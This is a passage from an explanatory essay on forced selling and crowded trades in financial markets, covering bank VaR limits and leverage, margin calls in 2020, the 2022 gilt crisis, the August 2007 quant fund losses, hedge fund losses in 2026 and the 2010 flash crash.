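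VaR figures are a poor test of Persaud's story, although these results seem to rule it out. VaR depends on both the volatility of the assets and the size of the position. If volatility doubles and a bank sells half its holdings to stay within its limit, its VaR doesn't change. Six banks could therefore all sell heavily to stay within their limits and still report flat VaRs, so the correlations between those VaRs would reflect only small, unrelated movements. Jorion acknowledged that banks might have cut their positions as volatility rose.

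Berkowitz and O'Brien's data also make large forced cuts less likely. For each bank, they fitted past profits and losses with a simple statistical model that adjusts quickly when results become more variable. At four of the five banks whose losses exceeded VaR, the VaR from this model was 80 to 250 percent higher from August to October 1998 than in the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs ranged from 20 percent lower to 30 percent higher. Sales by the banks could explain some of that difference. But Berkowitz and O'Brien report that none of the banks' models systematically tracked changes in volatility, so the banks' VaRs may not have reflected most of the turmoil, in which case VaR limits would not have forced them to sell.

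In total, the six banks lost more than their VaR on 16 days, when about 36 would be normal at the 99% level, so the figures were too cautious on average. But the slow models underestimated losses in those three months, when 14 of the 16 days occurred. At one bank, the losses that exceeded VaR did so by more than four standard deviations on average.

Trading profits are a better guide to whether banks owned the same assets, because banks with the same holdings make and lose money on the same days. Jorion found an average correlation of 0.163 between the 11 banks' quarterly trading revenues. He took this as evidence of diversification, which it was for most of the banks. But JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, which held 52 and 17 percent of the group's trading assets, had a correlation of 0.709. The average counts them as one of 55 pairs, with the same weight as any two small banks, although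 their trades would have moved prices far more. When Jorion weighted the banks by size, their combined trading revenue was negative in only one quarter, the third of 1998.

Quarterly figures also can't show a selling spiral that lasts a few days. If limits matter only in a crisis, a correlation calculated over five or eight mostly calm years will be low whether or not the limits are dangerous.

### Leverage and measured risk

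*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) provides stronger evidence that banks behave as if they had a VaR limit. It covers the three American commercial banks that traded most (Bank of America, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase) and five investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch). A bank that keeps its VaR equal to its capital has to cut its leverage when measured risk rises.

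The banks' VaR per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 until early 2007, then rose by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations. Their average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. The banks were shedding risk and reducing credit when the financial system was under the most stress.

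Adrian and Shin also measured the relationship between VaR and leverage for the five investment banks, using 185 quarterly observations. Under a strict VaR rule, a 1 percent rise in VaR per dollar of assets would lower leverage by 1 percent, but they found a fall of between 0.38 and 0.48 percent. If VaR per dollar of assets doubled, leverage would therefore fall by about a quarter instead of a half. Across all eight banks, the relationship was close to one-for-one during the crisis, which is consistent with a VaR limit that constrains banks only in bad times.

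These banks changed their leverage mostly by borrowing more or less, while their capital stayed fairly steady. Across all American securities dealers from 1990 to 2012, nearly every dollar of change in assets came with a dollar of change in debt. Leverage measured by share prices moved the opposite way, rising in the crisis because the market value of the banks' shares collapsed. Adrian and Shin use accounting values because they are studying how much banks lend, and those values are the right choice for a question about buying and selling assets.

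Part of the relationship between leverage and VaR per dollar of assets may be arithmetic. Total assets appear in both measures, so any change in safe assets will push the two in opposite directions. For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets, $5 billion of capital and a VaR of $1 billion has leverage of 20 and a VaR of 1 percent of assets. If it borrows another $100 billion to buy Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, its leverage doubles to 40 and its VaR per dollar of assets halves to 0.5 percent. The bank then appears to have followed the VaR rule perfectly, although no limit influenced its decision.

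The timing also suggests that reported VaR was not the main trigger. The banks' average VaR per dollar of assets peaked in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by options on their shares did. By then most of the fall in leverage had already happened. The banks were probably selling in response to something that reacted faster, most likely their lenders. Changes in leverage were more strongly correlated with the cost of insuring the banks' debt against default (−0.52) than with growth in VaR per dollar of assets (−0.33).

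In Adrian and Shin's own theory, too, lenders cap how much a bank can borrow, because its owners keep the profits from a risky bet while its lenders bear part of the losses if it fails. In the model, the best cap keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, which is equivalent to a VaR rule. When markets become riskier, lenders tighten the cap and the bank has to shrink. The theory implies that banks would still sell in a crisis if regulators abolished VaR.

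Large banks' losses exceeded their VaRs repeatedly in 2007 and 2008, again in clusters. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, conceded that those years had exposed serious deficiencies in risk models, including their treatment of liquidity. The clusters show that VaR had fallen behind the market, but a large enough outside shock would produce the same run of losses, so they don't show that VaR limits had made the market worse. They could, however, raise capital requirements faster than changes in VaR alone. A bank with ten days of losses above VaR could see its multiplier go from three to four, which raises the requirement by a third however slowly VaR itself is moving.

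### Margin calls in March 2020

Margin calculations don't use the 60-day averaging that Jorion relied on. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and takes the loss if one of them can't pay. Each day it collects variation margin from whoever lost money. It also holds initial margin, a deposit to cover what it might lose while closing a defaulter's positions, and it usually estimates that potential loss with a model much like VaR. Danielsson and colleagues pointed out that moving more derivatives into clearing houses would extend these margin rules to more of the financial system.

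Suppose a fund holds $100 million of futures with initial margin of 5 percent. If markets become volatile and the clearing house raises the rate to 10 percent, the fund has to post another $5 million within a day or so, even if it has lost nothing. If it doesn't have the cash, it must sell other assets or halve its futures position.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, initial margin on centrally cleared trades rose by roughly $300 billion, according to a later review by international regulators. This is direct evidence that clearing houses, using risk models, required a great deal of cash in the middle of a crisis. It doesn't measure forced sales, because many firms could pay from cash they already had. The total also rises when traders open new positions, for example to hedge, not just when the clearing house charges more for old ones.

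### Common news and the gilt sales of 2022

Even a perfect match between margin calls and sales would not show that one caused the other, because both respond to the same bad news. Jorion makes a similar point about tests for herding. Investors may trade in the same direction because they read the same news, follow the same price trends or exploit the same price gap between two markets. He cites a study of large traders in American futures, which found that changes in the positions of similar institutions had an average correlation close to zero. He thought even a high correlation would have been hard to interpret.

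The market for British government bonds, known as gilts, in September 2022 offers a partial way around this problem. British pension funds owe payments decades into the future, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, many funds had borrowed to hold more gilts than they could otherwise afford. Their lenders required collateral, and asked for more when gilt prices fell.

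Leverage made this dangerous. A fund with £100 million of its own capital and £200 million of borrowing could hold £300 million of long-dated gilts. If yields rose by one percentage point, the price of those gilts might fall 20 percent, cutting the fund's holdings to £240 million and its capital to £40 million. To return to its original leverage of three without new money, it would have to sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it had left. Other funds with similar holdings would need to sell at the same time. The rule here covered leverage and collateral rather than VaR, but a VaR limit forces selling in the same way.

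On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Gilt prices fell sharply, and many pension funds couldn't meet collateral calls quickly enough. Funds sold gilts into a market with few buyers. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated gilts, and the yield on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. The government had not changed its tax plans, so the earlier fall in prices was probably not entirely a judgment on them.

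The Bank's announcement would have raised gilt prices even without the pension funds' troubles, because a promise to buy bonds raises their price in any market and the Bank also postponed gilt sales it had planned. It ended up buying £19.3 billion of gilts, much less than the £65 billion it had been prepared to buy, which fits a market in which fear of further forced sales was causing much of the damage. But it is impossible to tell from the day's price jump how much came from relief about the pension funds and how much from having a central bank as a buyer.

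## Simulated portfolios and the quantitative fund losses of August 2007

Unlike the gilt sales of 2022, which followed bad news, the hedge fund losses of August 2007 began when there was very little news about shares. The S&P 500 rose 0.6 percent on Tuesday 7 August and 1.4 percent on Wednesday 8 August. Over the same two days, market-neutral funds, which were designed to be unaffected by whether the market rises or falls, began to lose money faster than ever before.

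Within days, Khandani and Lo recount, the press reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost between 5 and 30 percent for the month. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If returns followed the bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so his remark mostly shows that the bank's estimate of a standard deviation was wrong.

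The bad news in the summer of 2007 was about mortgages. Two Bear Stearns funds that invested in mortgage debt collapsed in June, and the Sowood fund lost more than half its value in July before selling its portfolio to a competitor. The quantitative funds, however, owned ordinary listed shares.

### How secretive funds came to own the same shares

A typical quantitative fund scored each company, bought the shares with the highest scores and shorted those with the lowest. Funds guarded their formulas closely, but any fund could buy the same decades of share prices and company accounts, and people who searched them for profitable patterns tended to find the same ones. For example, shares that were cheap relative to a company's assets had done well over the years, as had shares with strong returns over the previous six months. Academics had published many of these patterns for any fund to use.

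Many managers also used risk software from the same few suppliers, such as MSCI Barra and Northfield. Two managers may favour different shares, but if both use the same program to remove the same risks, their portfolios will probably become more alike.

The overlap extended beyond hedge funds. Newer 130/30 funds held $130 of shares long and $30 short for every $100 invested, and their managers mostly chose shares by similar methods. By one estimate, these funds had $75 billion invested in them by 2007. Even managers who picked shares by reading company reports had adopted some of the same ideas about value and earnings.

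All this makes overlap likely, but the funds' holdings were secret, so outsiders couldn't check.

### A simulated strategy as a detector of selling

Khandani and Lo took their test strategy from academic papers of 1990, ran it on public share prices and calculated what it would have earned. Each day it sets the following position in every share:

position = −(share's return yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

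Suppose three shares returned 4, 1 and −2 percent yesterday, for an average of 1 percent. The strategy shorts the first, takes no position in the second and buys the third.

The strategy works roughly as a market maker does. When somebody sells a share in a hurry, its price falls, the strategy buys it, and the price recovers once the selling stops. The strategy loses money if the selling goes on for days, because it keeps buying shares that then fall further. Khandani and Lo could therefore use its losses as a sign that somebody was liquidating a large portfolio.

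The simulated profits had been shrinking for years. The last column below gives the leverage that would have kept the average return at its 1998 level. Leverage here means the sum of long and short positions divided by capital.

| Year | Average return per day, at leverage of 2 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
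| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 |

No real fund earned the simulated 1995 return, which comes to 345 percent a year. The simulation ignores trading costs, even though the strategy would have had to trade nearly 4,800 different stocks every day. The decline in simulated returns after 1995 is more believable than their size. Khandani and Lo attribute it to competition, better trading technology, calmer markets and the growth in money invested in such strategies. By early 2007, the funds in just two equity categories of one hedge fund database managed more than $160 billion.

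Investors still expected the old returns, so managers borrowed more. Khandani and Lo had no records of actual leverage, so they used a ratio of 8 in their simulation, which they considered realistic based on the 2006 row of their table.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at leverage of 2 | Strategy at leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
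| Wednesday 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and leverage of 8 would have had about $75 left on Thursday evening. If it kept its leverage at 8, it would have recovered to about $93 on Friday. If it halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have ended the week with about $84. Most risk managers would recommend cutting risk after a 25 percent loss, and lenders may have insisted on it, but in this case it would have increased the fund's loss for the week from about $7 to about $16.

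Without the extra leverage, the three-day loss was 6.85 percent. Khandani and Lo calculate that this was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 daily volatility of 0.52 percent. But the same loss is only about 2.4 standard deviations based on its 2000 daily volatility of 1.68 percent, which makes it large but not extraordinary. Khandani and Lo argue that strategies of this kind helped to produce this decline in volatility, because buying losers and selling winners dampens price movements, and that managers then used the low volatility to justify more leverage. If that is right, the volatility estimates were fairly accurate as long as the funds kept trading and badly wrong once some of them had to stop.

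Losses also varied with company size. The smallest companies serve as a rough control group, because their shares are difficult to trade in quantity and large funds had little interest in them. When Khandani and Lo ran the strategy only on the smallest tenth of companies, it made money on all three days, about 2.5 percent in total. On the fourth-smallest tenth it lost 9.3 percent. On the largest tenth, where the strategy had never earned much, it lost 3.5 percent. Losses were worst among medium-sized companies, where large funds could trade profitably in bulk. Bad news about shares in general would not obviously produce this pattern.

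They also compare August 2007 with August 1998, when Russia's default ruined LTCM and other bond funds. They say that the strategy showed no sign of stress in 1998, and conclude that by 2007 trouble in credit markets could spread to shares in a way it couldn't before. This is slightly overstated, since their own table shows a loss of 1.6 percent on 31 August 1998 and a gain of 6.6 percent the next day, which is bigger than the rebound of 10 August 2007. But 1998 had nothing like the three heavy losses in a row of August 2007. Funds may have had less leverage in 1998, there was less money in the strategy, and fewer firms ran both bond and share portfolios.

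The simulation is good evidence that somebody was selling persistently, but weak evidence that funds owned the same shares, because a strategy that buys whatever fell yesterday will lose money in any prolonged liquidation, even if no other fund has similar holdings.

### Five factor portfolios and a simulated market maker

To look for overlap, Khandani and Lo needed portfolios that resembled what the funds might have owned before the losses began. In a follow-up paper, circulated in 2008 and published in 2011, they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index each month by five well-known measures, or factors. For each factor, they simulated buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth. Three factors identify cheap shares, and the other two identify companies that have recently done well. The last two columns of the table give the portfolio they think somebody was liquidating on each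 of two mornings.

| Factor | Companies in the top tenth have | 1 August | 6 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market | High book value for their share price | Long | Long |
| Earnings-to-price | High earnings for their share price | Long | Short |
| Cashflow-to-market | High cash flow for their market value | Short | Long |
| Price momentum | High returns over the past year, excluding the latest month | Short | Long |
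| Earnings momentum | Unusually strong recent growth in earnings | Short | Short |

The three portfolios of cheap shares had been drifting down since the start of July, while the two momentum portfolios rose. At about 10:45 a.m. on 1 August, the book-to-market and earnings-to-price portfolios dropped and the other three gained a little. Prices were back to normal by 11:30. A longer disturbance, centred on financial companies, began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m. The heaviest losses came on Wednesday 8 and Thursday 9 August. A price momentum portfolio with leverage of 8 would have lost about 31 percent in those two days.

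This account is less certain than its exact times suggest. Khandani and Lo identified the first episode partly by looking at charts, and they inferred which portfolios were liquidated by checking which simulated portfolios lost value. The two inferred portfolios agree on only two of the five factors. Either different funds were selling on the two mornings, or the method can't identify a seller's holdings very reliably.

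Trading volume is stronger evidence because it comes from real trades. For each day, Khandani and Lo checked how well the five rankings predicted which shares would trade most heavily. Factor funds own or short the shares at both extremes of the rankings, so those shares should trade unusually heavily when the funds close positions. In early August the rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading between companies, after never reaching 5 percent in 2007 before July. Volume doesn't show who was trading or why, though, and ordinary investors also had reason to sell some of these shares, because cheap companies are often in financial difficulty and a credit crisis is bad for them. Such selling could explain much of the slow decline in July, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of the following week's losses disappeared on the Friday.

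The follow-up also includes a faster version of the detector, a simulated market maker that every five minutes buys the tenth of shares that has just fallen most and shorts the tenth that has just risen most. On the first three days of August it earned between 0.04 and 0.07 percent per period. It lost a little on the 6th and 7th, then lost an average of 0.19 percent per period on the 8th and 0.10 percent on the 9th. Its next profitable day was 14 August. By contrast, the daily strategy's positions based on share returns of 8 August would have earned 8.2 percent for anyone able to hold them for five days.

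Khandani and Lo suspect that real market makers saw the first losses, realized that much more selling was coming and pulled out on 8 August. Many were hedge funds that traded at high frequency and had no duty to stay. The main argument for this is that losses were far larger on the 8th and 9th than earlier in the week, although trading related to factors other than price momentum was not much heavier. Fewer buyers would explain the difference. But the simulation shows only that market making was unprofitable, and their measure of price impact, which had been high since late July, did not jump again until Friday 10 August, after the worst was over.

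### The unwind hypothesis

Putting the two papers together, Khandani and Lo's explanation runs as follows:

1. A large fund or bank trading desk loses money on mortgage debt and needs cash, or decides to take less risk.
2. Mortgage debt is hard to sell, so it closes a market-neutral share portfolio instead.
3. Its trades move prices against every other fund with similar positions.
4. Those funds cut their own positions, because a lender or a rule such as a VaR limit requires it or because their managers are alarmed. Prices move further.
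5. Market makers who have been taking the other side lose money and withdraw, so each sale has a larger effect.
6. The selling runs out, or investors with cash notice that prices have moved for no good reason. Most of the losses reverse.

The last step has the best support. If investors had learned something bad about these shares, prices should have stayed where they were on Thursday night. The overlap in step 3 is likely, given the volume data and the pattern across company sizes. The first two steps are mostly guesswork. Khandani and Lo note that many funds finish valuing their July positions in early August, so some managers may have just learned the full extent of their mortgage losses. But they could not identify a seller, and they offer another explanation that fits equally well: several quantitative managers may have sensibly reduced leverage at the start of August without knowing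 how many others held the same positions.

In their first paper, Khandani and Lo thought that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By the second, they doubted that even those directly involved had understood the wider situation.

### Leverage, lenders and the number of competitors

Another explanation puts most of the blame on borrowing. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen describe two spirals that can turn a small loss into a large one. In a loss spiral, losses force a fund with a leverage limit to sell, which causes more losses. In a margin spiral, lenders also demand more collateral when prices are volatile, which lowers the limit. Brunnermeier applied the idea to the whole credit crisis. As Khandani and Lo summarise his argument, expected mortgage losses were no larger than the wealth lost when American shares fall 2 or 3 percent, so something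 must have amplified them.

Take a fund with $25 million of capital, $100 million long and $100 million short. Tuesday's and Wednesday's simulated returns cost it about $4 million:

- Its capital is now $21 million. To return to leverage of 8, it must cut its total positions from $200 million to $168 million, a reduction of $32 million.
- If its lenders also lower the maximum leverage from 8 to 6, it can hold only $126 million and must cut $74 million.

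The change in lending terms more than doubles the trading the fund has to do. It could also force funds with the same lender to sell at the same time, even if their managers chose completely different shares.

Leverage was necessary for losses on this scale. A fund with leverage of 2 that kept its positions all week would have lost almost nothing, and few lenders would have worried about it. But leverage can't explain which funds lost money, or why the losses started on a day when the market rose. A heavily indebted fund with unusual holdings would have had no losses on Tuesday and no reason to sell. The evidence for the margin spiral is also thin. Khandani and Lo had no lenders' records, so their work can't show whether lenders tightened their terms that week or managers cut positions on their own initiative.

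Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist, explained in 2009 why sensible managers might let a strategy become so crowded. An investor who knows what a share is worth can see crowding in its price and stop buying when the price reaches that value. Many quantitative strategies, such as buying the shares that rose most last year, have no price at which a fund should stop, and the fund can't see how many others are doing the same thing. Even if each fund invests a reasonable amount given its guess about the others, the total can be far too large.

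Managers could measure the falling profits and should have taken them as a warning, but they couldn't easily tell how much of the decline was due to competitors. Market-making profits also fall when markets are calm, and in 2001 American exchanges reduced the minimum price step from several cents to one, which cut the profit on each trade. Many managers seem to have responded to the decline by increasing leverage, which made their own exit more dangerous for everyone else.

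Stein also argues that a fund deciding how much to borrow ignores the losses that its forced sales would impose on others. Khandani and Lo similarly argue that if all funds agreed to borrow less, each would have an incentive to break the agreement and earn more than its rivals. Better information about crowding would help, but it might not be enough.

The funds may have shared positions, models and lenders, but the shared positions look decisive. A fund that chose the same shares by a completely different method would have suffered the same losses. Similar models mattered mainly because they led to similar positions. Shared lenders could have made the losses worse, but this has the least evidence. Soon afterwards, Rothman, an investment bank analyst whom Khandani and Lo quote, said the funds' risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our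 own contagion".

### The hedge fund losses of 2026

Goldman Sachs lends to hedge funds and can see many of their trades. In October 2026 it counted the days on which three kinds of fund had all done badly: stock pickers, who choose shares by studying companies; systematic funds, which use algorithms; and multi-strategy funds, which employ many teams with different approaches. According to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a trade-press article that credits Reuters for much of its Goldman data, all three had already lost more than 0.8 percent on three days in 2026 (4 February, 28 July and 15 October), after no such days between the Covid crash and the end of 2025.

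The first date doesn't quite fit. In a Reuters story on that day's losses, Mackenzie cites a Goldman note putting them at 0.84 percent for stock pickers, 1.9 percent for the share portfolios of multi-strategy funds and only 0.76 percent for systematic funds. Goldman may have revised the figure later. This hardly changes the general picture, because 22 October was worse, with the three groups losing 1.4, 1.9 and 1.3 percent, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *对冲基金三大股票策略首次同日跌超1% 多策略平台下跌1.9%* (2026).

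The number of days past the 0.8 percent threshold depends on funds' leverage as well as their holdings. If funds had borrowed more in 2026, the same fall in prices would have led to more days past the threshold.

The sales themselves are better evidence of overlap. In the five trading sessions from 8 to 14 October, hedge funds were net sellers of a Goldman basket of about 100 AI-related companies, including chip makers, data-centre firms and power suppliers. This reversed purchases they had built up since early 2025. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

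A shared theme fits the evidence better than a shared model. Human stock pickers lost money alongside algorithms, and they were unlikely to all be following the same formula. Some well-known quantitative firms also made money. D. E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7 percent in October and Quantedge gained 7.2 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*, while Millennium, a large multi-strategy firm, lost 2.3 percent. If a common quantitative model had been the problem, D. E. Shaw and Quantedge would probably have lost money too.

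The distinction is somewhat blurred, though, because Goldman described 4 February as a momentum selloff, and momentum is one of the five factors in Khandani and Lo's study. After a long rise in AI shares, a momentum program would have bought many of them because their prices had risen. An analyst who believed in AI would have bought them too and ended up with a similar portfolio. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether systematic funds also lost money on momentum in shares unrelated to AI, which the published totals don't show.

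A closer parallel to 2007 came the previous autumn. In October 2025, another Reuters story by Mackenzie reported that systematic funds had lost about 1.8 percent in four trading days, as funds in crowded trades rushed to get out at the same time.

The losses of 2026 also coincided with plenty of news. On 4 February, after the launch of a legal tool for Anthropic's Claude, investors worried that AI would damage existing businesses, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer sharp losses amid AI-led tech sell-off*. In October, a higher-than-expected US inflation figure revived fears of rising interest rates. On 15 October, South Korea's main share index fell more than 7 percent. Many stock pickers own more shares than they short, so they would have lost money on such a day even if no other fund had held similar positions.

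Hedge funds reduced their borrowing after the October losses at the fastest pace since March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Either spiral would require this, and such selling probably deepened the fall. But the best sign of forced selling in 2007 was how quickly prices recovered when it stopped, and AI shares had no lasting recovery in the weeks that followed. In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 10 percent and Nvidia 23 percent, and hedge funds lost more than 3 percent on average, according to JPMorgan data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Five weeks of falling prices could still include a lot of forced selling, but they look more like investors changing their minds about what AI companies are worth.

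## Account-level records of the flash crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC had account-level records of E-mini trades during the flash crash, whereas Khandani and Lo had to infer who was selling in August 2007. Staff of the CFTC and SEC published a joint report at the end of September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, who studied the records in most detail, published their final article in 2017.

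### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, recalled that markets were nervous all day on Thursday 6 May because of economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the crash that followed.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but an Associated Press source identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010).

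Traders had made only two single-day sales of this size in the previous year, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it used the algorithm that followed only volume, and finished in about 20 minutes.

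High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. According to the joint report, they built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 while the price fell roughly 3 percent. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold stocks or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500.

By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders in the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The company had been selling an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute, fast enough to use up the remaining orders by itself in under half a minute.

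| Time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The large sale begins |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The last plunge begins |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | Trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its starting level |

These prices come from a December 2010 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared their prediction with a fall of 5.1 percent, measured to a price of 1,070. Measured to the low, the fall was 6.4 percent, and more than one percentage point of that came in about a second.

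The exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds if the next trade would have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. On 6 May, the price began to climb five seconds after trading resumed.

The company had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, about twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The speed of its selling therefore can't explain the low by itself. Buyers had almost disappeared just before the pause and came back just after it.

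### Shares at a penny

Many shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, gives Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture as examples. Between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36, the New York Stock Exchange interrupted its normal automatic trading in all three to give buyers time to arrive. But other exchanges could keep trading them, so sell orders went to places that may have had even fewer buyers.

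Procter & Gamble fell about 37 percent and 3M about 21 percent, according to SEC testimony later that month. Accenture, which had opened above $40, briefly traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were priced at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Shares could trade at one cent because market makers, who had to post both a buying and a selling price, did not have to make those prices realistic. A firm that did not want to trade could offer to buy at a cent and sell at $100,000. Traders call these offers stub quotes, and they are harmless as long as someone else is offering a sensible price.

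On 6 May many firms' systems stopped trading automatically because prices had moved further than a preset limit or because the incoming data looked wrong. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to start again. With the sensible offers to buy gone, an order to sell at the best available price could reach a stub quote, a placeholder price far from the market. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the same thing happened to buy orders, and a share in the auction house Sotheby's changed hands at $100,000. Angel thought bad market data had made the crash worse, because the firms that normally buy when prices dip can't do so without prices they trust. The SEC has since banned stub quotes, as InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* reports.

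Many of the extreme trades came from small investors, including investors with stop-loss orders. Once the price falls to a set level, an ordinary stop-loss order becomes an order to sell at whatever anyone will pay. Someone who owns a $40 share and places a stop-loss order at $38 may therefore get much less than the roughly $38 they expected.

The Dow fell to about 9 percent below its previous close and ended the day down 3.2 percent. The part of the decline that lasted is consistent with the bad news from Europe. The rest reversed within half an hour, which makes it much harder to attribute to news than the crash of 1987 was.

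### Why volume misled the algorithm

At 2:45 p.m. trading volume was enormous even though almost no buy orders remained in the market. Volume stayed high because high-frequency traders were reselling nearly all the contracts they bought among themselves, which Gensler called "hot potato volume". According to the joint report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

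Here is a simplified version. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and the algorithm sells 9 percent of the last minute's volume. Each contract that it sells changes hands k times before it reaches someone who will keep it. Then:

this minute's volume = 10,000 + k × 9% × last minute's volume

If that goes on for long enough, volume settles at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09k).

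| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,990 | 989 |
| 3 | 13,700 | 1,233 |
| 6 | 21,740 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 52,630 | 4,737 |
| 12 | no limit | no limit |

Every row has the same number of investors who want to own the contracts. The rows differ only in how often the contracts are resold, and with nine changes of hands the algorithm sells almost five times as fast as with one. The arithmetic is the same as for the feedback gain, with volume in place of price and 0.09k as the gain, so volume no longer settles once k passes 11.

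A limit on price or time would have broken this loop. At the average volume of the three days before, selling 9 percent of volume would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole sale would have taken well over two hours.

It is less clear how much of the real acceleration came from resale between high-frequency traders. Volume on 6 May was 2.7 million contracts higher than the average of the previous three days. Each group's share of volume, given in the final article by Kirilenko and colleagues, implies that high-frequency traders accounted for about a quarter of the increase and that a mixed group, which probably included many arbitrageurs, accounted for nearly half. These figures cover a whole day and could hide a burst of resale within a few minutes, but they suggest that the algorithm would have sped up a good deal even without that resale.

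### Six kinds of account

The E-mini market has no official roles such as market maker, so Kirilenko and colleagues grouped accounts by behaviour. They identified the high-frequency traders and market makers from trading on 3 to 5 May and kept them in those groups for 6 May, so a firm that abandoned its usual caution during the crash would still count as a member of its group.

| Group | What puts an account in it | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
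|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest of the accounts that trade constantly and hold little | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | The other accounts of that kind | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | End the day with net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | The same, with net sales | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
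| Small traders | Trade fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |

Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, about 15 times as many as in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000. Opportunistic traders absorbed most of the remaining contracts, which numbered close to 34,000, probably while selling shares against the futures.

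The gap between fundamental selling and buying is almost exactly the 35,000 contracts that the mutual fund company sold in those minutes. Without those sales, fundamental buyers and sellers would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same. Others would probably have behaved differently, since many of the buyers came because the price was falling. The company accounted for less than half of the net sales by fundamental sellers. Some of the other sellers must have been selling because of Europe, and some because prices were dropping, but trade records can't be used to separate them.

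Together, the market makers never held more than 1,500 contracts, compared with about 4,000 for the high-frequency traders. Both groups bought as the price began to fall. Shortly before the trading pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick (a quarter of an index point), market makers bought about 15 contracts in the same second. During the crash they more or less stopped cushioning price moves, buying only about one contract in the same second and tending to sell a second later.

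High-frequency traders did not cushion price falls even outside the crash. In normal trading they sold about 31 contracts in the same second that the price fell by a tick, and Kirilenko and colleagues found no clear change in this while prices were collapsing. However, the estimate for those 13 minutes is rough, and the true figure could have been anywhere from about 18 to 47 contracts per tick. During the recovery the pattern changed, and high-frequency traders began to sell as the price rose.

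### What changed between the drafts and the article

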